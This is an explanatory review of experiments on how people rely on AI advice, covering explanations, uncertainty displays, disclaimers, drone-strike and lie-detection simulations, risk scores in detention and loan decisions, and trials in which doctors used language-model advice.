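Before chatbots were common, many researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice an AI's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argued that the evidence for this was weaker than it looked. In earlier studies, explanations had made people more accurate, but the AI was usually much better at the task than they were. In one study, people identifying deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. In such tasks, anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge that advice.

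Bansal's team therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In the main study, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

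People with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but showing them explanations along with the AI's confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy over showing the score alone. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

One of the beer reviews, which began with praise and ended with criticism, shows how this can happen. If the AI called the review positive and highlighted the praise, a reader could easily miss the ending. This kind of explanation presents evidence for the answer the AI has already chosen, and there is usually some evidence for a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in language models, because once a model has given an answer, the text most likely to follow is a confident argument for it.

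In signal detection terms, such an explanation lowers a person's criterion for accepting advice without improving her sensitivity. Whether that is harmful depends on the AI's accuracy and on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose software recommends accusing 100 employees, of whom 80 are spies, and an explanation makes officials 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. They will accuse eight more spies and two more innocent people. If a correct accusation is worth 1 and a false one is worth -4, the gain and loss are equal. If only 70 of the employees are spies, officials accuse seven more spies and three more innocent people, for a net loss of 5. The explanation is useful only if more than 80% of the recommendations are right, which is the agency's original decision threshold.

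Explanations do less harm when they help a person check the answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that overreliance was less pronounced when the AI highlighted the evidence for both a positive and a negative verdict. But people were slightly less accurate overall than when it highlighted only the evidence for its own answer. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing both sides only when the AI had low confidence, which did not significantly improve accuracy, although there were signs that it moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

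The effort needed to check an explanation also matters. Research on explainable AI has found that people ignore an explanation if it is harder to understand than the task itself. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) concludes from controlled studies that an explanation's value depends on the effort it requires. For example, an official can quickly check an explanation that points to a particular entry in a building's access log. A page of fluent speculation about an employee's motives would take her days to check, so she will probably either accept it or ignore it.

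Studies of language models suggest that readers use cues such as contradictions in place of a full check. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers listened to people think aloud as they used ChatGPT, and noticed that contradictions made them more suspicious. Contradictions are a good warning sign, but they appeared in only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers that the researchers prepared for a later experiment, so a reader who looked only for contradictions would have had no warning about the other nine.

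Extra material can also leave people too sure of their own conclusions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help. When those with help misjudged a claim, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw retrieved documents were more confident than those who saw only a model's explanation, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

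### References and stated trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references even if the references were irrelevant or invented. Trust usually fell once people checked the references and found the problem. The value of a reference for an irreversible decision therefore depends on whether anyone opens it, and judging by the clicks in Kim's experiment, many people don't.

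*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a design that does more of the checking for the reader by breaking a language model's answer about research papers into separate claims and linking each claim to its evidence. Twenty-six people used both this design and an ordinary version. They reported significantly less trust in the language model with the new design, but neither their reliance on its answers nor their confidence changed significantly.

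With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. The researchers also suggest that users became more skeptical of the model but trusted the surrounding software, so the two effects offset each other. In Kim's experiment, by contrast, hedges changed people's answers but not their ratings of the system's ability and honesty. A designer who measured only stated trust would have judged PaperTrail a successful warning and might have dismissed the hedges as useless.

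### Uncertainty within a long answer

A single hedge at the start of a long answer does not show which part is doubtful. Software can now estimate uncertainty for each word or each step of the reasoning, but *U-Lens* points out that readers still have to decide which doubts matter for their task. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing this information. Their 192 participants had degrees and experience with language models but did not work in medicine. They answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI and, as in Kim's experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants could open the AI's links or use a search panel next to its answer.

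One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red.

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Agreement rose for both right answers (88.6% compared with 82.7%) and wrong ones (57.3% compared with 51.7%). Some participants said the shading helped them find what to check. But the shading was based on token probabilities, which depend on wording as well as accuracy, so readers who assume an unshaded word is correct may be misled.

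The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked the answers less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, they replaced outside evidence with the AI's assessment of itself. An intelligence officer who did the same would learn less from independent sources before accusing someone, despite feeling less certain.

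None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and average accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group. The researchers suggest this is partly because the displays used the AI's own uncertainty estimates, including overconfident ones. Kim's hedges had appeared on half the answers, which may have made people more cautious in general. Participants in the newer study were already wary. Even without an uncertainty display, they agreed with the AI less often than the people who saw plain answers in Kim's experiment (67% compared with 81%), and many mentioned that chatbots had given them false information before. The two studies recruited different kinds of people, so this does not show that the public has become more careful.

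No experiment appears to have varied only the headings, bullet points or tables in an AI's answer and measured whether people then acted on it. Villavicencio's displays come closest, but they differed both in how the software calculated uncertainty and in how the result looked, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Given the effect of length, a well-organized answer might plausibly seem more reliable than the same facts in a plain paragraph, but headings and tables could also make errors easier to find.

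Records of real conversations are unlikely to settle this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that these records show what users type next, but mostly not what users believe or later decide. A doctor might read a neatly formatted answer and then operate, but the chat record would end with the answer.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Some designs aim to make people more careful with any kind of advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three of them in an experiment with 400 Americans. Each person answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers made about half of the advice bad. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 26 cents for accurate answers.

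A control group saw ordinary advice with a short explanation. The second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it, because the AI might not know their full situation. The third group saw pink or red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw the AI argue for an answer without stating it, or leave out the last step of the calculation for the beans, so people had to work out the recommendation.

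The researchers looked only at cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. They calculated how often people followed advice that would improve their answer, which here is called helpful advice, and how often they followed advice that would not. They then divided the first rate by the second to get the *appropriate reliance ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both kinds of advice equally often. On the logic questions, the results were:

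| Design | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and hidden answers significantly reduced overreliance. People in those groups also followed less of the helpful advice, though that drop was not statistically significant, and neither design significantly improved the ratio. Only the disclaimer significantly improved it, and the evidence was modest because the researchers ran many comparisons without adjusting for the risk of chance findings, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars of beans.

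When an act is irreversible, a design that reduces overreliance can be worthwhile even if it leaves this ratio unchanged. Suppose that following advice on the logic questions meant making an accusation, and that 100 pieces of advice were helpful and 100 were not. The table below shows the total if each correct accusation adds 1 and each false one subtracts either 1 or 4.

| Design | Total if a false accusation costs 1 | Total if a false accusation costs 4 |
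|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 10 | −158 |
| Disclaimer | 27 | −105 |
| Highlighted words | 14 | −100 |
| Hidden answer | 21 | −90 |

The disclaimer does best when both kinds of error are equally bad. When a false accusation is four times as bad as a correct one is good, hiding the answer does slightly better because it leads to the fewest false accusations. The differences between the three designs are too small to be reliable, but all three do much better than ordinary advice. In this example, ignoring the AI would be better still, since the total would be zero. The advice was wrong half the time, and no design made people careful enough to use it for a decision with a threshold of 80%.

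The results were different when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. When they had to finish the AI's calculation themselves, the share who moved at all toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved toward helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think the arithmetic was worth the effort. Highlighting made people less likely to adopt helpful advice completely, though they still adjusted their estimates toward it. People can adjust a numerical estimate partway, but they can't do that with a yes-or-no decision such as whether to fire a missile.

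Highlighting reduced overreliance on the logic questions in Bo's study but increased agreement in the newer study by Villavicencio and colleagues. One difference is that Bo's participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice, which the researchers note can itself make people more careful. An organization that adds highlighting without this step may not see the same reduction in overreliance.

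Across all the groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more when they had followed unhelpful advice or ignored helpful advice than when they had handled the advice well. Among those who followed the AI, only the disclaimer group gained less confidence from unhelpful advice than from helpful advice. If the same happened at the security agency, the officials who had just been misled would often be the most willing to make an accusation.

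The disclaimer is also the easiest of the three designs to add, but each participant saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer, which would be another case of the cry-wolf effect.

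## Experiments in which people may decline to answer, accuse, detain or kill

Most of the experiments with percentages and hedged wording required an answer, so a doubtful participant could only choose between the AI's answer and her own. A surgeon or a security official can also do nothing. Several research teams have given participants that option, allowing them to say "I don't know", let a possible liar go, release a defendant or hold back a missile. These experiments come closer than most to measuring people's decision threshold, because it directly affects how often they hold back. How often they hold back also depends on what they believe, and an AI can change both their beliefs and their threshold.

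In all but one of the experiments, participants only simulated the act, with at most a little money at stake. The exception was a field experiment in a court. Holding back was also final, so participants could not postpone the decision until better evidence arrived.

### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone saw the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers. They didn't tell participants that its advice was almost always wrong.

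In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. In the repeat, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with access to it. Wrong answers carried no penalty in either experiment.

In the other three experiments, some participants won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

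| Design | AI advice | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake | Right, no money at stake | Right, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Payment rule explained once | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Reminder at every question | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Reminder at every question | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
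| Reminder at every question | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

In the last experiment, where advice appeared automatically, the people without AI behaved much like those without AI in the previous experiment. They declined 35% of the questions when no money was at stake and 39% when it was.

People were somewhat more careful with the AI when money was at stake. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. But the money did little to restore their willingness to decline. Of every 100 questions in that experiment, people with money at stake and no AI got about 27 right and 32 wrong and declined 41, while those with AI got about 16 right and 76 wrong and declined 8.

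Participants rated their confidence only in the experiment that explained the payment rule a single time. The scale ran from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. With money at stake, it was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

### Belief or threshold

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty before they respond when a fluent answer is in front of them. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the AI made people more confident without changing how much certainty they required. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, people should answer if they are more than 50% sure. Someone who is 74% sure can expect to win almost 5 cents by answering. Greater confidence alone could therefore have nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses.

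People without AI reported an average confidence of 37.7 with money at stake, yet they declined only 21% of the questions. If they had answered only when they were at least 50% sure, their average confidence could not have been below 39, even if they had rated every declined question at zero. Unless they did not treat the scale as a probability, some of them must have answered when they thought they were probably wrong, so their threshold for answering was too low even without AI.

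A better test would compare people with the same stated confidence. If people who are 40% sure answer more often with AI advice than without it, the advice has lowered their threshold for answering. The averages in the paper cannot show whether this happens, but the researchers have posted their data, so the comparison may be possible. They do not settle on an explanation. People may trust the AI, find it easier to commit when an answer is available, or lack the doubt that would normally make them pause.

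The belief explanation also predicts the weak effect of money. Introducing equal gains and losses raises the confidence needed to justify answering from zero to 50%, but this changes little for people who are already about 75% sure. Another, more mundane possibility is that the AI gives people something to copy when they would otherwise have nothing to write, as when someone who has never seen a film is asked what car a character drives.

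Because the researchers made the advice wrong, people could not have done better by following it, but they may still have had good reason to expect it to be right. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to such models could reasonably give an AI's answer about a film a 75% chance of being right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

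Another test would be to tell people that the AI is unreliable on visual details. The warning should lead people to answer "I don't know" again if the AI had inflated their confidence, but may do little if the AI had lowered the confidence they need before they answer.

### Deciding whether to fire a missile

The most serious simulated act was a drone strike. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 students control an imaginary armed drone over 12 sites. At each site, the students saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The students said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and then fired or withdrew.

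The robot disagreed with students half the time, regardless of who was there. It had introduced itself as fallible, and it gave its verdicts in plain speech, without percentages. The experiment therefore tests how a verdict affects a decision to kill, but provides little evidence about how a higher or lower confidence score would have changed that effect.

Students reversed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed and kept it 99% of the time when it agreed. When the robot disagreed, 62% of their final decisions about the missile went against their first identification. Their first identifications were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54%, only slightly better than chance, when the robot disagreed.

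A second experiment, run online with 423 American adults, produced larger effects. Participants reversed 67% of their identifications and 67% of their missile decisions when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their identifications 68% of the time for an animated humanoid that spoke and gestured, and 65% of the time for a box-like machine that showed its verdicts as text.

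Participants identified the target and then decided separately whether to fire a missile. They changed their identifications and their missile decisions at almost the same rate, so the robot seems to have mostly changed what they thought they had seen. If it had mainly made them readier to fire, they would have changed their missile decisions much more often than their identifications.

However, students who gave in to the robot held their new beliefs weakly. They rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, about the same as before, but still had to fire or withdraw. Withdrawing was not a safe choice for someone in doubt, because the instructions said that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. An official who can keep watching a suspect does not face this dilemma, and the same weak belief would give her a good reason to wait.

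Students had some reason to defer. Those who deferred had started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who did not. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They never learned whether they had been right. If someone believed the robot was right 90% of the time and it disagreed with her half the time, she could conclude that she was only guessing rather than that the robot was faulty.

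### Reversals toward killing and toward restraint

In both experiments, people who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to reverse their decision than people who first thought they had seen enemies. The paper's coefficients imply that the odds of reversing the missile decision were a little over twice as high after a first answer of "enemy". People were therefore more easily swayed by random advice to call off a strike than by random advice to launch one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that in real decisions, too, people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm someone than by bad advice to refrain.

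A higher threshold for killing would produce this pattern. Someone who requires 80% certainty to fire and only 20% to withdraw will abandon a planned strike after a modest doubt but will need strong evidence to start one. The pattern could also arise if people were surer of themselves when they remembered a civilian symbol. The analysis of reversals cannot rule this out because it accounted for whether the first answer was right but not for how confident the person was.

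Such advice is unsafe despite the asymmetry. People in both experiments reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed, and in this example, someone whom the advice has made 85% sure could still strike under the 80% threshold.

### Trainee officers with labeled video

People with some military training, who could see the target for themselves, were much harder to sway. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a 2024 paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, published by the Australian Army's research center, reports an experiment with trainee officers from the country's army, navy and air force. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues 500 meters away and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip a person appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse. Trainees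 had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips carried text labels, some correct and others incorrect, that imitated the output of an object-recognition AI. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 trainees who watched clear footage. The researchers then darkened and blurred the clips to make the labels more useful. They again found no significant effect among 27 new trainees, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

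The paper also reports that trainees were reluctant to shoot, with accuracy in the clear footage of 96% when the correct decision was to hold fire and 69% when it was to shoot. The paper's own statistical model contradicts this. For incorrectly labelled clear clips of a person in military clothing, it estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision when the person had a rifle and only 32% when the person had a camera. Trainees must therefore have shot most of the people with cameras in those clips.

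The percentages seem to be grouped by what the trainees did. Trainees were right 96% of the time when they held fire but only 69% of the time when they shot, so almost a third of their shots were at someone who posed no threat. The camera's unusual shape probably explains many of the mistakes. Blurring lowered the two figures to 86% and 63%. Most of the trainees' errors were needless shootings, and correct labels did not detectably reduce them.

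The difference from Holbrook's drone task probably has more to do with the evidence available than with military training. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, while the trainees had time to keep looking at the person. Many trainees also said that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, whereas Holbrook's participants had no way to notice mistakes. Yet the trainees were overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong. Resistance to AI advice does not protect anyone when it comes from misplaced confidence in one's own perception.

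### Accusing someone of lying

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), accusing someone of lying could cost that person a small amount of money. Participants wrote true and false statements about their weekend plans, and another 2,040 people each judged one statement. Judges earned 50 pence for a correct judgment. The writer was guaranteed a £2 bonus only if the judge did not accuse them of lying. Judges knew that half of the statements were lies.

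The researchers trained a lie-detection algorithm on the statements, using BERT, an early language model from Google. The algorithm was right 67% of the time, while judges without it were right 46% of the time, about what guessing would give. It classified 64% of the statements as lies and was right about 63% of those.

One group had no algorithm, one always saw the algorithm's verdict, and one could buy the verdict for 5 pence. In the last column of the table, each correct accusation counts as 1 and each false one as −4, as in the security agency example.

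| Algorithm's verdict | Accusations per 100 statements | Correct | False | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 19.2 | 7.8 | 11.4 | −38 |
| Shown to everyone | 30.4 | 18.4 | 12.0 | −29 |
| Available for 5 pence | 31.8 | 16.3 | 15.5 | −46 |

Showing everyone the verdict raised accusations by more than half, and almost all the additional accusations were correct. Selling the verdict raised accusations by about the same amount but added more false ones than showing it to everyone did. With these values, accusing nobody would still have given the best total, zero.

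Without the algorithm, judges believed 81% of authors and accused the other 19%. Among people who saw a verdict without asking for it, a "lie" verdict raised the accusation rate by 21 percentage points, while a "truth" verdict lowered it by 6. "Lie" verdicts therefore changed more decisions, even though people followed only 40% of them, compared with 87% of "truth" verdicts. Most "lie" verdicts were still rejected because the accusation rate was so low to begin with.

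The judges' caution is easy to justify. A judge who knew that the algorithm's accusations were right 63% of the time, and who cared only about her own bonus, should have accused every time, because accusing earned 13 pence more on average than letting the author off. But if an accusation cost the author his whole £2, a judge who cared about his money even a fifteenth as much as her own would have had reason not to accuse. Judges did not know the 63% figure, so some may have thought the algorithm was less accurate than it was.

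By contrast, the third of participants who bought the algorithm's verdict followed 85% of "lie" verdicts and 94% of "truth" verdicts. To test whether these participants were already more inclined to accuse, von Schenk and colleagues let a fourth group request the verdict and then withheld it. Those who requested it accused 28% of authors, not significantly more than the 21% accused by those who did not.

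Buyers may have accused so often because sharing the blame with the algorithm lowered their threshold for accusing. The questionnaire answers better support another explanation, that buyers believed the algorithm. People were more likely to request the verdict if they thought the algorithm outperformed the average person or themselves, or if they expected it to make few false accusations. How guilty they expected to feel about a wrong accusation did not predict whether they requested it. Paying for advice may also commit people to using it, but the researchers did not test this by varying the price.

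### Resistance to confident accusations

Von Schenk's algorithm output only "true statement" or "false statement". *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) added a confidence score. Its 373 participants each judged ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation. They saw a fictitious AI's verdict on each statement, marked on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 89% of the time and others that it was right 54% of the time.

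Participants placed their own slider an average of 19 points closer to "truth" when the AI judged a statement deceptive, and about 5 points the other way when it judged a statement truthful. The more confident the AI was, the further they moved from its verdict. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident AI judgments, especially accusations.

Part of this result comes from how the researchers measured it. Suppose a participant always sets her slider halfway between the middle and the AI's position. If the AI is at −10, she chooses −5, which is 5 points away. If the AI is at −40, she chooses −20, which is 20 points away. By the researchers' measure, she resists the confident accusation four times as much, even though the AI's confidence has made her more convinced that the author is lying. Someone who had to accuse or acquit might well accuse only in the second case.

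The halfway rule cannot explain everything, because it would apply equally to both verdicts. Departures from "lie" verdicts grew larger as the AI's confidence rose, while departures from "truth" verdicts did not change significantly in size. People seem to be especially suspicious of confident accusations.

A higher threshold for causing harm is unlikely to explain why participants disagreed more with the AI's accusations than with its acquittals, since the people who wrote the statements lost nothing and participants earned nothing for being right. Psychologists have found that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, as truth-default theory holds. Participants who start out believing a statement will disagree more with an accusation than with an acquittal, even if they give the AI's opinion the same weight in both cases. Participants who rated their own lie-detecting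 ability more highly also departed further from the AI's verdicts (a correlation of 0.34).

Whether such resistance is a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants with the accurate AI scored 0.76 at separating lies from truths, while the AI alone scored 0.90. Participants with the inaccurate AI scored 0.57 and that AI scored 0.54, so they were no less accurate for departing from its verdicts. They also departed further from their AI's verdicts than participants with the accurate AI did, which was sensible. However, the finding that the AI's accuracy changed how its confidence affected people is fragile, because it disappeared when the researchers included 120 participants they had originally excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

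### Detaining defendants and granting loans

The clearest evidence of a changed threshold comes from Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. In their online experiment, 2,140 members of the public simulated government decisions about whether to detain a defendant before trial and whether to grant someone a loan. Some of them saw an algorithm's risk estimate. The researchers examined both whether the estimate improved people's predictions and how heavily people weighed risk when they decided.

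Estimating a risk is different from deciding how much risk to accept, because decisions about jail and loans don't depend on risk alone. A judge also has to consider the harm that jail does to a defendant who might be innocent, and a government lender has to consider how much an applicant needs the money. Suppose two officials both think an applicant has a 30% chance of failing to repay. One reached that figure alone and approves the loan because the family badly needs it, while the other sees "risk: 30%" on a screen and refuses. Since their beliefs are the same, the display must have changed how much risk the second official will tolerate.

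Green and Chen found this kind of shift in both tasks. Seeing a risk score made people more sensitive to differences in risk when they decided on detention, and more averse to risk in general when they decided on loans. A better prediction can therefore lead to a worse decision if it draws attention away from factors the algorithm does not measure.

It is also hard to say which choice is cautious in either task. Refusing a loan avoids a loss that the government may never recover, but it is the harsher outcome for the applicant. Detaining someone may prevent a crime, but that person can't get back the days spent in jail. A display that makes people more averse to risk can therefore promote an irreversible act or prevent one, depending on which risk it measures. The scores in this experiment measured only the danger of being lenient, not the chance that detention or refusal would turn out to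 be needless.

These participants were not judges or loan officers, and their decisions sent nobody to jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) provides a partial real-world check through a field experiment in which a judge received risk scores for some arrestees. It found suggestive evidence that the scores led to stricter decisions for men with high scores and fewer needlessly harsh decisions for women. This resembles the greater sensitivity to risk that Green and Chen found, but the scores may also have changed the judge's beliefs about the arrestees. In Kentucky's courts, by contrast, changing the recommendation alone changed judges' decisions.

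### When people act on AI advice and when they resist it

The quality of people's own evidence explains much of the difference between these experiments' results. AI advice had the most influence when people were relying on a half-remembered symbol or had no idea of the answer, and it had no detectable effect when they could watch the target on a screen. Irreversible decisions can be made in either situation. A surgeon can study the scan herself, but an analyst who receives a name from software that has searched millions of messages may have no evidence of her own to check it against.

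The lie-detection experiments are an exception. Judges had almost no ability to spot lies, but they still rejected most of the accusations they had not asked for. They started with a strong belief that people are honest, and they knew that an accusation would cost someone money. Both protections can be missing on the job. An investigator sees people already under suspicion, so she may not start by assuming they are honest. If she requests the software's report herself, she is also more like the judges who paid for a verdict than those who received one unasked. The judges who paid followed 85% of the software's accusations.

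Resistance to severe advice is useful only if the advice is not accurate enough to act on. An algorithm whose accusations are right 63% of the time falls below the security agency's 80% threshold, so even the judges who followed 40% of its accusations would have been too trusting for the agency's purpose. If an AI's accusations were right 89% of the time and no further investigation were possible, the same reluctance would leave real spies in place.

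It is still uncertain how much a higher confidence score adds to the pressure to act. Of these experiments, only the one by Loconte and colleagues varied the AI's confidence from case to case, and its slider could not show how many people would have gone through with an accusation. The others compared people with and without advice, or with different kinds of verdict. A future experiment could vary the score, ask participants for their own probability, and then let them accuse, acquit or pay for another check. This would measure the threshold for acting directly and show whether a confident AI makes people give up the chance to learn more.

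## Trials with doctors and patients

Doctors take irreversible actions as part of their job, and their years of training help them judge an AI's advice. Most trials of how they use that advice rely on written cases or old images, so no patient can be harmed. These trials also tend to score the diagnosis rather than the treatment.

### Wrong advice and diagnosis

Studies from 2023 suggested that experience gives doctors only partial protection against bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. A high grade normally leads to a biopsy. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists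 a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Also in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians also recommended treatments based on their diagnoses (Medical Xpress, 2023). According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), advice from a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognize the bias.

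Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the advice was error-free on every case. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

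Graders who did not know which advice each physician had seen scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

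The gap between the groups was probably larger on the flawed cases than these averages suggest, because the averages include three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Some of that gap may exist because correct advice helped the comparison group, rather than because flawed advice misled the other physicians. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much each effect contributed.

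### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a percentage rating and a colored traffic light. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

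According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produced a confidence score for the recommendation, and the system averaged the three scores. GPT-5.1 also generated the recommendation, so only two of the scores came from other models. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

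Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% average about 82%, so one model's low rating is enough to turn the light red. Average ratings of 86% and 99% both turn it orange, so a surgeon who requires 95% certainty before acting would need to see the number as well as the color.

The physicians saw the average accuracy, the rating and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. If most of the benefit came from the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, a hospital could get the same benefit by putting one sentence on the screen. If it came from the lights directing attention to the right cases, it depends on how well the raters catch errors. They may catch planted errors more easily than ordinary ones, because language models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. A trial with a separate group for each cue would show which one matters.

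The overall score also combines cases with correct and incorrect advice. A warning can make people reject both, as happened in the photo experiment when participants learned that the AI was overconfident. For an irreversible treatment, a hospital would want to know how many incorrect and how many correct recommendations people rejected because of the cues.

### Seeing the advice first

Another possible safeguard is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who each judged 12 photographs of skin conditions. Some participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Others saw the AI's suggestion from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the suggestion had disappeared.

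Members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of them. When people saw only its answer and confidence score, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points if the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points if it was wrong. Adding a written explanation from GPT-4V, a now outdated language model, increased the gain to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1.

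Physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph, and without the AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Correct suggestions helped them greatly and wrong ones made almost no difference, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which is better evidence for the role of expertise.

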